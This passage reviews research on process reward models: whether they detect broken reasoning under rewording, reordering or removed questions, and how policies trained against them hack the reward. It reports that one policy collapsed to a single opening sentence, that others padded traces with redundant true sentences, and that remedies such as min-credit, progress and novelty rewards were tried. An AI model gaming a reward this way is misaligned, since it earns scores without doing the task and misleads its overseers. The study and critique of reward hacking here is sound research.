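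When Wang and colleagues trained a judge on verdicts alone, its rationale consistency fell. With the combined reward, it rose from 25% to 37%, which is partly expected because the reward measures nearly the same thing. Two judging benchmarks provide more independent evidence. With the combined reward, the judge scored 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, about 3 and 7 points higher than with verdicts alone.

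The checks on the Thinking Reward Model's labels compared only verdicts. The experts agreed with 90% of them, but the study doesn't report whether they objected to the same detours or invalid steps as DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a reason for each verdict, so researchers could compare those reasons with the experts' own. They couldn't do this for the Thinking Reward Model, because it learned only from the verdicts and returns only a number.

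## Whether trained reward models notice broken logic

A scorer that returns only a number can't explain its verdict, but researchers can change a trace and see whether the number moves. A sound scorer has to pass two tests. Its score should stay about the same when someone rewords a trace without touching the inferences, and it should fall when someone breaks an inference. If *R* is the score of a trace, the change to look at is

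Δ*R* = *R*(changed trace) − *R*(original trace).

Take the trace "Pip is a wren, so Pip is a bird. Pip is a bird, so Pip has feathers."

| Change | Expected Δ*R* |
|---|---|
| Reword the last step: "Being a bird, Pip must have feathers." | About zero |
| Swap the two steps | Clearly negative, because the trace now uses "Pip is a bird" before deriving it |
| Delete "All birds have feathers" from the problem | Clearly negative, because a premise is missing |

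Neither test means much alone, because a scorer that gave 0.9 to everything would pass the first, and one whose score fell after any change would pass the second. The original trace also has to be sound, since a score that starts at 0.02 can barely fall. The expected values assume that the score is meant to measure the reasoning. If it instead estimates the chance of a right answer, the swapped trace may deserve the same score as the original, because it still leads to "yes".

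### Removing or replacing the question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested four open reward models. Two were PRMs from the Skywork-o1 family, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The others were an outcome reward model and a PRM, both built on Llama-3.1-8B. They removed one part of the input at a time: the question, the first half of the steps, the last half, or every step, leaving only the final answer. They also paired the solution with a different question or replaced the numbers in the question with random ones.

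The first test measured how much the smaller Skywork model's scores changed, using 32 solutions per question. Removing the question changed the scores least, a different question changed them more, and random numbers changed them most, especially on grade-school problems. Removing all the steps also had a large effect. But the test measured absolute changes, so a broken trace whose score rose counted the same as one whose score fell.

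The best-of-N results show the consequences more clearly. The table gives each reward model's average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems. The Skywork models chose among 16 solutions, and the Llama models chose among 8 from a much weaker policy. The last two entries for Skywork 7B are recalculated because the printed averages don't match the results they summarise.

| Reward model | Single solution | Full input | No question | No first half | No last half | Wrong question |
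|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.5% | 64.6% | 65.4% |
| Skywork 7B | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 66.4% | 65.5% | 64.5% |
| Llama, outcome | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 32.6% | 24.0% |
| Llama, PRM | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 30.8% | 29.7% | 23.2% |

Removing the question barely changed the Skywork models' improvement over a single solution, but that improvement was only 2 or 3 points to begin with. The Llama outcome model's improvement fell from 10.4 points to 7.4. With the wrong question, both Llama models did slightly worse than a single solution.

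### Does a stable score mean the model ignores the problem?

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly judge whether a solution is coherent, and that explicit comprehension of the problem matters less than people assume. This is a weaker claim than saying that a model doesn't understand the problem if its score barely changes when the question is removed.

That inference rests on the premise, often false, that a solution makes little sense without its question. Complete solutions tend to repeat the question as they go. If one begins "Jeff's office is 3 miles from his home, so commuting there and back comes to 6 miles a day," a teacher who had lost the question sheet could still mark nearly every line. A scorer would therefore give fairly stable scores with or without the question, whether or not it understood the problem, so we can't use stable scores to judge its understanding.

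The results with the wrong question are more informative. The Llama models lost their whole advantage, whereas a scorer that ignored the question would give a solution the same score whatever the question was. The models must therefore compare the question with the solution when they have both. Xu and colleagues call this a check of consistency rather than causality, but checking that a solution fits its question is a large part of checking that it is right.

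A fairer test would use solutions whose only fault is misreading the question. If Jeff's work is 8 miles away in the question but 3 in the solution, every later step can be correct, and the mistake is visible only when the solution is compared with the question. A reward model that takes the question into account should score this solution high without the question and low with it. Replacing the numbers in the question comes close to this test, and it moved the Skywork scores more than any other change to the question.

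The results from removing half of a solution are ambiguous too. A solution without its first half is incoherent because it uses results it never derived, so a scorer that checked coherence should react to the cut. Xu and colleagues take the reaction as a sign that the models rely on the familiar shape of a complete solution, which would explain it equally well. A solution without its last half may contain no bad step, but a PRM that estimates the chance of success should still score it differently because the work isn't finished.

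### Rewording a solution and corrupting it

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, applied both tests to the same two PRMs, Skywork's 7B model and the Qwen team's released 7B model. They had GPT-4o edit solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways, four that keep the meaning and four that change it. The table gives the average change in score.

| Change | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
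| Reword a step | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make it more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the clauses within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Substitute an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |

Meaning-preserving changes moved most scores by less than 0.1, so both PRMs pass the first test for ordinary rewording. However, the researchers hand-checked only the pairs whose scores moved by more than 0.5, and dropped any they found faulty. This could remove some large changes and make the PRMs look slightly steadier than they are.

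The second test gave mixed results, and the paper's account of them is somewhat inconsistent. According to its text and plots, an unrelated question typically cut Skywork's score by about 0.8 and left Qwen's almost unchanged, but the averages indicate the opposite. Skywork's mean change was −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most about 15% of its scores can have fallen by 0.8 or more. It is therefore unclear which of the two PRMs is better at spotting a mismatched question.

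In one example, the inserted sentence assumes without justification that *a* and *b* are both above 20. Qwen's score often fell by nearly 1, but it hardly changed for a substantial group of solutions. Skywork's scores fell less overall. ProcessBench contains many flawed solutions, so some of those whose scores hardly changed may have already scored near zero.

The two PRMs' different training targets explain much of this. Skywork's score estimates the chance of success, and Tiwari and colleagues use its value at the last step. Qwen's PRM is trained to find the first error, so they use its lowest step score. If Jeff's solution is paired with a question about the length of a rope, its lines still contain no miscalculation, so a detector of wrong steps may not mark any of them down. But six miles a day can't be the length of a rope, so an estimate of success should drop sharply. This prediction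 matches the paper's text but not its averages.

Inserting an unsupported assumption reverses the expectations. An error detector should flag the assumption, but an estimate of success should not fall if the rest of the calculation never uses it and still reaches the right answer. Changing the numbers in the question should affect both kinds of score, because the opening step then contradicts the question and the answer is normally wrong. Both PRMs reacted more to this change than to any other.

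The results show that each PRM misses some kinds of corruption, and that a developer can use the PRM's training target to predict part of what it will miss. The fixed-text results don't support the stronger conclusion by Tiwari and colleagues that current PRMs work as "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers". Changing only the numbers in the question leaves the solution exactly as fluent as before, yet it lowered Qwen's score by 0.85 on average.

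### Adding and reordering steps

Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, report much less stable scores under changes that should make no difference. They used 4,687 solutions to 1,000 problems, having planted an error in about half of the solutions they generated. They then changed the solutions in three ways:

- They inserted steps that restate earlier results.
- They moved steps that don't depend on each other. If a solution computes *a* = 6, then *b* = 4, then *a* + *b* = 10, the first two steps can trade places.
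- They added confident phrases such as "clearly" or "by definition".

These changes are not meant to affect whether the final answer is right. For each PRM, the table gives the correlation between score and correct answers before the changes, then how much each change lowered that correlation. The percentages in brackets are the shares of solutions whose score rose by more than a tenth.

| PRM | Correlation before | Restatements | Reordering | Confident phrases |
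|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 (22.4%) | 0.152 (32.8%) | 0.011 (6.5%) |
| Qwen | 0.434 | 0.089 (47.6%) | 0.035 (21.5%) | 0.015 (13.9%) |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048 (11.8%) | 0.115 (30.2%) | 0.020 (9.5%) |
| DeepSeek-Math | 0.395 | 0.093 (38.8%) | 0.049 (15.1%) | 0.010 (8.1%) |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059 (1.9%) | −0.014 (1.4%) | 0.002 (2.8%) |

RLHFlow's scores look stable mainly because they had little correlation to lose.

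These results agree with the finding that style hardly matters, at least for wording. The confident phrases are the only change here that affects wording alone, and they lowered the correlation by at most 0.020. Restating and reordering change how many steps there are and where they appear. Tiwari and colleagues made no such changes, since they reordered only within a single step.

The aggregation rule matters as well. Shihab and colleagues averaged the step scores, whereas Tiwari and colleagues took the last or the lowest. If a solution has *k* steps with an average score of *r̄*, and someone inserts *m* restatements with an average score of *r*(new), the mean changes by

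*m*/(*k* + *m*) · (*r*(new) − *r̄*).

Restatements that score above the average raise it, as splitting a good step does, but leave the lowest score unchanged. Much of Qwen's 47.6% could therefore come from the averaging. The different thresholds add to the apparent conflict, because a rise from 0.50 to 0.56 counts as inflation here but falls within the 0.1 that Tiwari and colleagues treat as stable.

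The effect of reordering is harder to dismiss. Shihab and colleagues explain it as random noise in the scores, but in their plot for Math-Shepherd, the scores of flawed solutions rose after reordering while those of correct solutions stayed roughly the same. Averaging may again be part of the reason. Math-Shepherd estimates whether a step can still lead to the right answer, so its scores may stay low after an error that the solution never corrects. A six-step solution with an error at step three might score 0.9 twice and 0.1 four times, a mean of 0.37. Moving two sound, independent steps ahead of the error would raise the mean to 0.63 without correcting the error.

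Some of the reordered solutions may also have deserved a different score. Three annotators checked a sample and found that 11.3% of the reorderings were invalid, mostly because a step lost something it depended on. The researchers removed the invalid cases they found, but the annotators checked only 500 changed solutions in total, so others probably remain.

### Correcting for surface features

Even a PRM whose scores change little when a step is reworded sometimes gives a high score to an obvious error. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the PRM scored a step 0.973 even though it stated that 5 ≤ *x* ≤ −5, which no number satisfies. Cases of this kind made up 49.5% of all errors in the paper's experiments.

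They blame a confounder, a third factor that affects both the text and its training label. Suppose labellers tend to approve steps that use stock phrases or have a certain length, whether or not the steps are correct. A PRM trained on those labels will learn to reward the phrases. If *X* is the reasoning, *Y* the score and *Z* the surface feature, the standard correction, called backdoor adjustment, is

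*E*[*Y* | do(*X*)] = Σ *E*[*Y* | *X*, *Z* = *z*] · P(*Z* = *z*).

The adjusted score is the average of the scores a step would get at each possible value of the feature, weighted by how common each value is. If a step would get 0.9 with the feature and 0.5 without it, and 30% of all steps have the feature, its adjusted score is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62. This score is the same whether or not the step itself has the feature.

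To find the features, Song and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the PRM's internal activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. They then looked for features that were much stronger or weaker in high-scoring wrong steps than in all other steps. To adjust a score, they set those features to a range of typical values, ran the PRM on each version and took the weighted average of the resulting scores.

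When the adjusted scores guided a step-by-step search, average accuracy across three policies and two PRMs rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on grade-school problems. Accuracy improved in all twelve comparisons. The scores of high-scoring wrong steps fell by only about 0.04 on average, while adjusting randomly chosen features changed almost nothing. A drop of 0.04 would leave the impossible inequality with a score of about 0.93, but it can still help a search, which only has to rank one candidate above another.

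The gains don't show that surface features caused the errors. The selection method finds anything that distinguishes high-scoring mistakes, which could be a topic or a type of calculation as easily as a phrase. The labels also look unreliable. The appendix gives two more examples of high-scoring errors, but both solutions are correct as printed. They don't contain the mistakes that the accompanying text describes, such as a missing minus sign.

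Biased labellers also can't fully explain the fault. Math-Shepherd's labels come from sampled completions, with no one judging the style of a step, yet the correction helped it more than Qwen on MATH, by an average of 3.4 points compared with 2.3. Xie and colleagues describe another way the fault can arise, in which a wrong step gets a good label because the policy fixes the error later. Rewording a solution barely changes its score from Qwen or Skywork, which is evidence against the extreme form of Song and colleagues' account, in which the PRM mainly detects the surface feature. A weaker version could still be true, because a search picks the highest-scoring candidates and will find rare errors that a PRM overrates.

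### From mathematics to code

A PRM trained on mathematics can also judge programs, which suggests that it has learned more than the habits of mathematical writing. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues trained one 72B PRM on mathematics and another on code, then used each to choose among solutions to programming problems. Across three policies and four benchmarks, the mathematics PRM did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, tied in two and did worse in two. For the smallest policy, it averaged 60.0%, against 58.5% for the code PRM and 55.4% for a majority vote.

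Chen and colleagues attribute the transfer to a preference for familiar patterns of reasoning. For each response, they recorded which of a reference model's weights mattered most, then compared these profiles between mathematics and coding. The similarity was 26.75 for responses in general and 30.95 for those each PRM scored highest. They also show a response that gets a higher score for reconsidering its approach.

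The evidence that the PRMs favor familiar patterns is thin. Both tend to pick correct solutions, which may resemble one another more than failed ones do. If so, similarity would rise even without such a preference. The paper gives no margin of error for the similarities, and one example of reconsidering can't show whether the PRM rewarded the reconsidering itself or the better reasoning it led to.

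Transfer also seems to depend on the task. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) tested three PRMs, including the Qwen team's 72B model, on programs that analyse data. One, ThinkPRM, raised accuracy from 32.7% to 40.0% when it chose among 16 attempts, but none of the three beat a majority vote. The PRMs often missed "silent errors", where the code runs without raising an error but flawed logic produces a wrong result. They also penalised failed attempts that were reasonable ways to explore the data.

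In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,595 solutions to scientific and logical problems in which people had marked the first error. The 13 PRMs they tested were much worse at finding errors in these solutions than in mathematical ones, and tended to approve flawed steps. Prompted language models tended to report too many errors instead. In the purely logical problems, over 80% of the errors were conclusions that didn't follow from the available information.

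### Which faults the scorers miss

PRMs do best when a fault puts a visibly false statement into the trace. They react strongly to numbers that contradict the question, and on PRMBench they detected false statements better than missing prerequisites. *MedPRMBench* (2026) describes a PRM that still had this gap after training on medical reasoning with the same kinds of planted error used in the test. It detected 97.5% of the steps with quantitative errors but only 53.4% of those with a missed prerequisite. It was neither lenient overall nor prone to flagging sound reasoning, with false alarms on only 2.0% of the sound traces.

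Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing coherence in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*. They took correct solutions to mathematics problems and damaged the reasoning without changing the answer. They deleted a premise from the question, shuffled the steps, removed an essential step, or had a language model write a circular argument for the same answer. A judge can't detect any of these changes by checking the final answer.

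Sun and colleagues report that PRMs fail on these damaged solutions in much the same way as general reasoning models. The nine reasoning models they tested could mostly recognise the circular arguments, but the wording may have helped, because it changes along with the logic in these solutions. In one circular solution, Jeff owns 20 toy trucks because of a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave that solution full marks, but another judge could reject prose like that without noticing that the argument is circular.

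Claude Fable 5 did best overall, recognising 83.4% of the damaged solutions as flawed, while GPT-5 recognised 51.6%. Many of the models struggled with shuffled steps, and all did poorly with missing steps. On an easier set, 195 people averaged 74.5% accuracy but were close to chance on missing steps.

That last result may be because readers differ in which omissions they accept. Deleting a line can leave a fused step, so the category comes closer to testing atomicity than anything else here, but it can't distinguish a fused step from a real gap. *LSR-Ben*, by contrast, used a language model to re-split its solutions into steps of similar size, which removes most of the variation that a test of atomicity would need.

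A clean test of coherence would reorder one sound solution twice, once preserving the dependencies between steps and once violating them. Both versions would contain the same words, and a scorer that tracks coherence should penalise only the second. *EST-PRM* covers the harmless reorderings, and Sun and colleagues' shuffled solutions cover the harmful ones, but neither study compares the two for the same solution and the same PRM. An equivalent test of atomicity would compare "Pip is a wren, so Pip has feathers" with the two-line version, but none of these studies makes that comparison.

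## What happens when a model is trained to raise its step scores

A PRM can judge ordinary solutions well and still fail as a training reward. Tests measure its scores on a fixed set of solutions, but a policy in training keeps writing new ones. If the PRM scores some of these too highly, training makes similar solutions more common.

### How rare errors become common

Suppose a policy's attempts at a problem fall into three groups (the figures are invented):

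| Kind of trace | Share before training | PRM score |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 10% | 0.9 |
| Flawed, with a low score | 89.9% | 0.2 |
| Flawed, with a high score | 0.1% | 1.0 |

This PRM gives a badly wrong score to only one trace in a thousand. If a system uses it to choose among 16 attempts, about 1.6% of those sets will contain an overrated trace, so the error does little harm.

Training is different. With the usual penalty for moving away from the original policy, weighted by β, the best policy gives each trace a probability proportional to

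original probability × exp(score/β).

With a penalty of β = 0.1, training raises the share of overrated traces in the output from 0.1% to about 3%. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.02, the share rises to about 60%, and the rest are sound. The PRM hasn't changed, and it would still be right on 99.9% of the original policy's traces.

Real training stops short of this optimum, and a policy can only learn to exploit a PRM error if its outputs sometimes trigger that error. But as the policy changes, it starts to write text unlike anything in the PRM's training data, and the PRM may make more errors on such text.

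### High scores with almost no right answers

Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on AIME 2024 problems, using a PRM's score as the only reward. They used GRPO, a common algorithm that compares several responses to the same problem. They tried two PRMs, Skywork's 1.5B model and the Qwen team's 7B model.

| PRM | Reward during training | Accuracy | What the policy learned to write |
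|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Peaked at 3–4% | Elaborate but flawed solutions |
| Qwen | Reached 1.0 within 100 steps | Fell to 0% | One opening sentence |

The paper's headline result, a reward above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, combines the two runs.

Under the Qwen PRM, the policy ended up always writing "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reward was this PRM's lowest step score, as in the fixed-text tests, and the sentence got the maximum score because it makes no mathematical claim that could be wrong. With Skywork's PRM, the reward was the estimated chance of success at the last step. An empty response would get a low estimate, so the policy wrote text that resembled a serious solution.

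To find out how much of the Skywork reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had the trained policy attempt problems from AIME 2025. They then reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics and scored them again. The original policy averaged 0.246, the trained policy 0.641, and the reworded solutions 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared was

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 ≈ 43%.

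The remaining 57% may reflect extra steps or a more elaborate layout rather than better reasoning. Rewording would preserve any of these, and accuracy during training stayed near zero. The 43% could also be too high, because Tiwari and colleagues report no reworded solutions from the original policy. If rewording lowers the score of any text from this model, part of the drop isn't due to training.

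Still, the drop of 0.169 is much larger than the average change of 0.02 that rewording ordinary solutions caused in the scores of Skywork's larger PRM. The comparison is imperfect because the two PRMs differ in size, but it fits the idea that training pushes a model toward wordings to which the scorer is unusually sensitive.

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so an accuracy figure of 3–4% represents about one problem, and such a small policy could solve hardly any of the 30 before training. The runs show that the reward can rise without any improvement in accuracy, but not what would happen on problems that the policy already solves half the time. Both Skywork's 1.5B PRM and the Qwen PRM failed as training rewards, although only Skywork's was easy to fool in separate attacks that optimised text directly against the scorers.

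### Raising the score through the structure of a trace

A policy can also exploit how many steps it writes and what it puts in them. Here are four ways it could do this in the problem about Pip the wren:

| Pattern | Invented example | Why it can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated or trivial steps | "Pip is a bird. As noted, Pip is a bird." | Each sentence is correct and may earn its own reward |
| True steps that add nothing | "Pip is a wren, which agrees with the facts provided." | The step is true, and the scorer doesn't ask whether it helps |
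| Extra length | Ten lines on why the question deserves careful thought | More steps can mean a larger total |
| Omission | "Let's think about Pip carefully. Yes." | A trace without inferences has no wrong ones |

The Qwen run is an example of omission. Extra length raises the reward most when the reward is a sum of step scores, and Cheng and colleagues found that training on such sums collapsed almost immediately.

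Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, ran into the other two patterns. They trained small reasoning models to answer questions about a supplied passage, with a PRM that checked whether the passage supported each sentence of the trace. When the final answer was right, a supported sentence earned 1 and an unsupported one −1. When the answer was wrong, every sentence got −1. (They call supported sentences "faithful", which here says nothing about whether the trace reflects how the model reached its answer.)

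The models learned to write supported sentences that contributed nothing. One question asked which film's director was born earlier, *Wild City* or *Codine*. The policy repeatedly wrote that Ringo Lam directed *Wild City* and Henri Colpi directed *Codine*, and that this "aligns with" the passage. The trace included both men's dates but never compared them. Almost every sentence was true, so a PRM that checked only for support had little basis for lowering the trace's score.

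This happened even though the policy earned step rewards only when its answer was right. Checking the answer prevents a policy from earning rewards for an empty or hopeless trace, but a padded solution with the right answer passes just as a concise one does.

Length alone is an unreliable sign of this kind of gaming, because models trained without step scores can also write long traces. In the same study, policies trained only on answers used about 1,030 to 1,800 tokens per sample, compared with 200 to 340 for policies trained with step rewards and penalties for repetition.

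### Training against scorers with known faults

In most experiments, researchers infer reward hacking from wrong answers or revealing examples because they can't compute the true quality of every trace. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can compute it. A set of access rules allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the tool, the target domain and the user's role. The model has to explain the decision by naming the features responsible. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can find every *minimal sufficient reason*, which is a set of features whose values determine the decision regardless of the other features, and which would no longer do so if any feature were removed.

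The program then scores an explanation on two quantities. Precision, *p*, is the share of the named features that belong to some minimal reason. Recall, *r*, is the largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation covers. The true score is

F1 = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*),

with deductions for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. Suppose three features determine the decision. Naming exactly those three gives a score of 1. Naming them along with five irrelevant ones gives a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, so the score falls to 0.55.

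Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4B model against deliberately faulty versions of this check and separately scored every explanation with the exact version. Before training, they measured how often each faulty scorer preferred the worse of two explanations, counting ties as half. The model's true score, given by the exact version, started at 0.731. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two training runs.

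| Scorer used as the reward | Prefers the worse explanation | True score after training | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 | Better explanations |
| Are the named features enough to fix the decision? | 20.8% | 0.667, 0.639 | Padding |
| Recall only | 13.2% | 0.692 | Padding |
| Is the stated decision right? | 50.4% | 0.714 | Almost no learning signal |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 14.3% | 0.678, 0.648 | Weaker learning signal |
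| Random errors on 5% of features | 4.3% | 0.821 | Small loss |
| Can't tell three similar features apart | 3.0% | 0.844, 0.806 | Little or no harm |

The scorer in the second row can't penalise irrelevant features, because adding features never makes a sufficient set insufficient. The model learned to name more of them. In one run, the average number of features named rose from 5.1 to 8.6 even though the explanations became shorter, so a length penalty wouldn't have penalised the extra features. On new rules, the faulty scorer gave the first of these models an average of 0.940, while the exact check gave it 0.667.

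Checking only the decision failed for another reason. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so all attempts at a problem earned the same reward, and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps.

Some large scoring errors did no measurable harm. In one run, the language model Claude Haiku identified the named features. At the start, it rated explanations at 0.884 on average, when their true score was 0.731. Training still ended at 0.865, about the same as with the exact check. The algorithm compares attempts at the same problem, so a scorer can overrate all of them as long as it ranks them correctly.

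Arunkumar and colleagues summarise the pattern in a formula:

loss in true score ≈ *k* · *s* · *u*.

Here, *s* is how often the scorer prefers the worse explanation, *u* is the share of training steps in which the rewards differed, and the loss is relative to training with the exact check. They estimated *k* at 1.81 for scorers that overrate explanations on average and 0.77 for those that underrate them. With *s* = 0.2 and *u* = 0.6, the predicted losses are 0.22 and 0.09. A plausible reason is that training can move the model towards an overrated explanation, whereas underrating mostly discourages some good explanations. The higher estimate for overrating supports Agrawal and colleagues' view that accepting a wrong step does more harm than rejecting a right one.

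Arunkumar and colleagues fitted the formula after the first set of runs, and its numbers changed to 0.57 and 0.18 in a second implementation. The scorer in the table's second row did worse than the exact check in all ten replication runs, but by only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally. They identified the model's starting ability as one factor in the size of this loss. When they gave Phi-3.5-mini more initial training, the loss rose from 0.017, which could be chance, to 0.087. A more capable model may be better at finding outputs that the reward model scores highly.

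None of the study's faulty scorers was a trained PRM, and the task was explaining access decisions, not solving mathematics problems. However, PRMs often give redundant steps high scores on fixed text, which resembles the fault that caused padding in the study. The study suggests that such an error matters more than its frequency implies, because the policy can easily add redundant steps to raise its score.

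Padding can raise even the true score in a different setting. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested the models on real access rules, the padding model had the highest F1, 0.779, compared with 0.740 and 0.745 for the models trained on the exact check. It named nearly every feature, which raised recall by more than it lowered precision.

### Changing how step scores become rewards

Several remedies change how the PRM's scores are combined rather than the PRM itself. Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, addresses the incentive to add steps. It credits each step with the lowest of its own and all later scores, rather than their sum. Suppose the steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9. Summing gives the first step a credit of 2.8, and adding another step that scores 0.9 would raise that to 3.7. Under PURE, the first step's credit is 0.2, and adding good steps can't raise it. Cheng and colleagues reported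 that PURE matched the accuracy of answer-based training in about 30% as many training steps.

Using the lowest step score as the reward gives a model an incentive to leave steps out. If each step has a 5% chance of getting a low score, a ten-step trace has about a 40% chance of containing at least one, compared with 5% for a one-step trace. When Tiwari and colleagues used the minimum with the Qwen PRM, the policy stopped doing mathematics. This doesn't contradict the results Cheng and colleagues got with PURE, because they used different models and problems. PURE also assigns credit to individual steps rather than giving the whole trace one reward. Together, the results suggest that the minimum needs to be combined with a second reward that an empty trace can't earn.

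Rewarding the change in score after each step addresses both incentives in principle. Neither repeating "Pip is a bird" nor adding "Let's think about Pip carefully" should change the chance of a right answer, so neither step gets a reward. In 2024, Setlur and colleagues reported that adding such progress rewards improved accuracy by more than 6% over training with an outcome reward model.

The weakness of rewarding changes in score is that they add up to the final score minus a starting score that is fixed for each problem. Tiwari and colleagues' Skywork run rewarded that final score, so the policy had essentially the same incentive over a whole trace, and it learned to inflate its reward. Differencing stops the policy from gaining reward by repeating itself, but it can't correct a PRM that scores elaborate text as progress.

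Nie and colleagues use a related comparison. When the PRM flags an unsupported sentence, the policy rewrites the trace from that sentence onward. If the original trace scores 0.2 and the revised one 0.8, the shared opening in effect receives the average, 0.5, while the old ending gets 0.3 less and the new ending 0.3 more. This credits the part that changed without rewarding additional steps. Without this comparison, the word-overlap accuracy of their 1.5B model fell from 62.3 to 54.3, and the share of answers supported by the passage fell from 79.8% to 67.2%.

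A bound on the total reward is another way to remove the incentive to write more. Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, train models to solve problems with images, using a reference solution in place of a PRM. Each step has to state a result, and a program compares these results with the correct ones in the reference. Each reference result can be matched only once. The process reward is

(number of matched steps) / (number of steps written).

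A trace of four matched steps gets a reward of 1, but adding two copies of earlier steps lowers it to 4/6, or 0.67. A trace with a wrong answer gets no process reward.

However, the formula measures the fraction of written steps that match the reference, not how much of the reference the trace covers. A policy that writes a single step containing the final result also scores 1/1. If it splits a reference step into three smaller ones, the intermediate results may match nothing and lower the score. The reward can therefore favour fused steps over atomic ones. Training begins by imitating solutions with 3 to 12 steps and penalises moving away from that style, which may keep the policy from fusing steps.

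Li and colleagues report an average gain of 4.0 percentage points over models that hadn't gone through any of their training, so this figure doesn't show how much the process reward adds beyond checking the answer.

### Penalising steps that add nothing

Nie and colleagues added two penalties to counter the padded traces. The simpler one applies when a trace repeats too many short word sequences. Removing it lowered their 1.5B model's accuracy from 62.3 to 54.7.

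The other, an information-gain penalty, targets paraphrases. A small language model measures how similar each sentence is to every earlier one. A sentence counts as redundant if its closest match is above 0.9 and the passage supports it. The penalty is 0.2 for the first paraphrase of the same earlier sentence, 0.4 for the second, and so on, until the reward reaches zero. The first paraphrase therefore still receives 0.8 and the fourth 0.2. Training reinforces sentences whose reward is above the average for the problem, so it could still reinforce one or two paraphrases.

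The information-gain penalty had a much smaller effect. Without it, average accuracy was 61.1 instead of 62.3, though it was slightly higher on one of the five question sets. Scores varied by about 0.6 between runs, so the benefit is modest at best. Similar wording is an imperfect sign of redundancy. "Pip is a wren, so Pip is a bird" and "Pip is a bird, so Pip has feathers" share most of their words, but each makes a new inference. A stricter threshold could therefore penalise atomic reasoning.

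A logic solver can test for new information directly. Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, train models on logic puzzles and require each step to include a formal statement as well as an explanation in English. The solver checks whether the statement follows from the problem and whether earlier steps already imply it. A statement counts as new if it follows from the problem but not from the earlier steps, and doesn't merely repeat one of the original clues. Suppose the trace has already established that Pip is a bird:

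| Next statement | Follows from the problem | Already follows from earlier steps | Counts as new |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pip is a bird." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Pip is a bird or Pip can sing." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Pip has feathers." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Pip can sing." | No | No | No |

The solver has to leave out the clues when it checks the earlier steps. All valid deductions follow from the clues, so if the solver included them, no deduction would count as new. It does include the general rules of the puzzle, such as the rule that no two people live in the same house.

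The reward favours new deductions, penalises contradictions, and considers whether the steps fit the final answer. Training with this reward raised accuracy over the strongest training method based only on answers. The largest gains across four models were 15.4 percentage points on ZebraLogic, a set of grid puzzles, and 11.4 on AR-LSAT, which uses questions from a law-school admission test.

However, the test doesn't measure coherence or atomicity. The solver compares each statement with the whole problem, not with the premises that the step cites. If the policy writes "Pip is a bird, so Pip has feathers" before deriving "Pip is a bird", the solver still counts "Pip has feathers" as valid and new. A fused step passes for the same reason. Irrelevant deductions can pass too. If the problem mentioned beaks, "Pip has a beak" would count as new even though it doesn't help answer a question about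 feathers.

The policy also translates the clues into formal language, and the solver checks the steps against that translation. Ali and colleagues discourage poor translations by reducing the reward if the translated clues contradict each other or don't lead to a unique answer. A wrong translation could still pass both tests, and the solver could then accept steps that follow from the translation but not from the original clues.

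### Adding an answer reward

The simplest way to discourage empty traces is to reward the answer as well. Cheng and colleagues obtained their best model by adding answer-based rewards for about 10% of the training data, which also further reduced reward hacking. Stricter schemes from Nie and colleagues and from Li and colleagues reward good steps only when the answer is right. Under either scheme, "Let's solve this problem step by step" would receive almost no reward.

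The drawback of this protection is that a policy that makes nine sound inferences and then gets the final step wrong receives no credit for the nine. When every attempt at a problem is wrong, the step scores no longer show which attempt was better, although that was one of the main reasons for using them.

### How much step rewards help

Nie and colleagues' results show that step rewards are promising but that their effect is difficult to measure. The table gives average word-overlap accuracy on five question sets.

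| Policy | Before training | Trained on answers only | Nie and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.9 | 38.7 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 60.2 | 63.7 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.3 | 69.9 | 73.7 |

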